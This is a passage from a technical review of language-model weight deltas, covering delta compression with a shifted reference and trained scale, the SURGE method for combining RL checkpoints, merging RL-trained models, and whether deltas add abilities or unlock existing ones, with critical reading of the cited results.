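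They then train two numbers per task, the size of the shift and the scale of the compressed delta, to match the uncompressed model's output on unlabelled test inputs. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 models on seven language tasks. Without compression, the average is 81.9.

| Compression | Original reference | Shifted reference | After training both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of entries dropped | 72.4 | 77.5 | 81.2 |
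| 98% dropped | 63.9 | 67.4 | 79.7 |
| 99% dropped | 61.3 | 62.5 | 76.3 |
| One bit per entry | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.2 |

The shift alone helps at moderate compression but adds only about one point when 99% of the entries are removed. For RoBERTa models at 98%, it lowers the average from 74.4 to 73.9. Most of the improvement at high compression comes after training, which also changes the scale.

One RoBERTa result suggests that the scale may matter more than the reference when most delta entries are dropped. On a sentiment task with 99.8% of entries dropped, training moved the shift from 0.49 to −0.06, almost back to the original reference, cut the scale to 0.30, and raised accuracy from 50.9% to 80.1%. A smaller scale reduces the noise from random dropping, whatever the reference. Training only the scale, with the pretrained model as the reference, would show how much the shift adds.

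### Subtracting the start of RL

SURGE, the method from *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combines a more accurate checkpoint from an RL run with one that gives shorter answers. If *Wₐ* and *W_b* are their weights, the combined matrix is

$$W = W_b + U_k U_k^{\top}(W_a - W_b)V_k V_k^{\top}.$$

The weights from the start of RL cancel out of the difference *Wₐ* − *W_b*. They matter only for choosing *Uₖ* and *Vₖ*, the strongest singular directions of the more accurate checkpoint's RL update.

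A control took those directions from the checkpoint's full weights instead, without subtracting anything. On the AIME24 maths test, a 1.5B model combined this way scored 41.67%, compared with 54.17% for ordinary SURGE and 50.83% for the more accurate checkpoint alone. The directions from the full weights captured 28.5% of the RL update's squared norm, while those from the update captured 95.9%, close to the method's 95% target.

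Each model answered the 30 AIME24 problems four times, so the two versions of SURGE differ by 15 correct answers out of 120, and SURGE beats the more accurate checkpoint by only four. The control was worse on all nine maths benchmarks, which makes the evidence for subtracting the reference stronger than AIME24 alone would make it. SURGE also averaged higher than the original checkpoint across the nine benchmarks, at 55.3 compared with 53.3.

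The control uses no reference checkpoint, so it doesn't test whether the start of RL is a better reference than an earlier checkpoint. This model was distilled before RL, so subtracting the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would be a more informative comparison.

### Merging RL models

Wu and colleagues found that sparse deltas from RLVR are hard to combine, though one might expect them to combine easily because they change fewer of the same weights. The table gives their results for averaging pairs of models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which itself scores 86.0 on GSM8K and 71.5 on MATH.

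| Pair | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, averaged | MATH, separate | MATH, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 87.3, 90.8 | 82.4 | 72.5, 80.1 | 63.0 |
| RL: MATH-RL and GPG | 87.3, 84.2 | 83.0 | 72.5, 77.6 | 63.3 |
| RL: Oat-Zero and GPG | 90.8, 84.2 | 78.4 | 80.1, 77.6 | 60.8 |
| SFT: Aryabhata and Satori | 86.8, 86.2 | 94.2 | 71.5, 45.5 | 71.9 |

Every averaged RL model scored below both of its parents and below the base. Merging the SFT pair clearly improved performance on GSM8K. On MATH, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 13.4 points over the mean of the two parents, but one parent was very weak. The merged model scored only 0.4 points above the base.

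With 1.5B models, the merged SFT pair also scored below the mean of its parents on MATH, at 45.3 compared with 49.0. The three RL pairs lost 11 to 17 points. Two of those RL pairs have identical scores on both tests (55.64 and 47.34) although they combine different models, so at least one of the entries may be a copying error.

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to sparse, nearly orthogonal updates. Their own 7B results don't support sparsity as the cause, since the least sparse pair of RL models, Oat-Zero and GPG, lost the most on both tests. Near-orthogonality is also an unlikely cause, because Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors were close to orthogonal and adding them worked well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* treats near-orthogonality as a condition for successful addition.

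The size of the losses is also surprising. If two deltas each change the output by a divergence of *K* and don't interact, their average changes it by

$$\frac{K + K}{4} = \frac{K}{2}.$$

The averaged model's output should then be closer to the base's than either parent's is. This estimate relies on the same approximation as leverage, which was accurate to within 6% for the four smallest deltas in Shiromani's dropping tests. A fall of 8 points below the base would have to come from a strong interaction between the updates, small errors that build up over long answers, or a fault in the merging or evaluation.

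Wu and colleagues also merged the 7B models using DARE, randomly dropping 90% of each delta's entries, and the merged RL models scored within two points of the plain averages. This fits Shiromani's rule, under which all the RL deltas he measured should lose little at that rate. Tolerating random dropping and merging well are therefore separate properties.

Wu and colleagues also propose a merging method. When two updates have opposite signs, it keeps the one its model's output is more sensitive to. For the first pair in the table, it scored 86.6 on GSM8K and 70.8 on MATH, much better than averaging but below both parents. They tested only Qwen and DeepSeek models and note that the merged model is usually worse than the better parent.

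### Abilities already present at the reference

If adding a delta raises a checkpoint's score, that shows the delta's effect at that checkpoint, but not that the delta contains the ability. The Llama 3 70B base scores 4.4 on GSM8K and its instruct version scores 93.3, but the base may already be able to solve many of the problems and fail to give its answers in the expected form. Adding the delta would raise the score whether it adds the ability to solve the problems or only corrects the answer format. The rank-1 experiments raise the same possibility, since an unmodified base model came close to the trained model's accuracy when given the first 20 tokens of an answer.

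Leverage also cannot distinguish a delta that teaches the model something new from one that makes it use something it already knows. Either can change the output a great deal, and the KL divergence could be equal in both cases. Telling them apart would require testing the reference checkpoint itself, for example with worked examples in the prompt or many attempts at each problem.

In the continued-pretraining experiment by Cao and colleagues, the model's knowledge of the new document came from the continued pretraining, because Meta had made the instruct delta before the model saw the document. At most, the delta helped the model use that knowledge in its answers. Comparing the final model only with the original instruct model, which scored zero, would not have shown which of the two weight changes supplied the knowledge.
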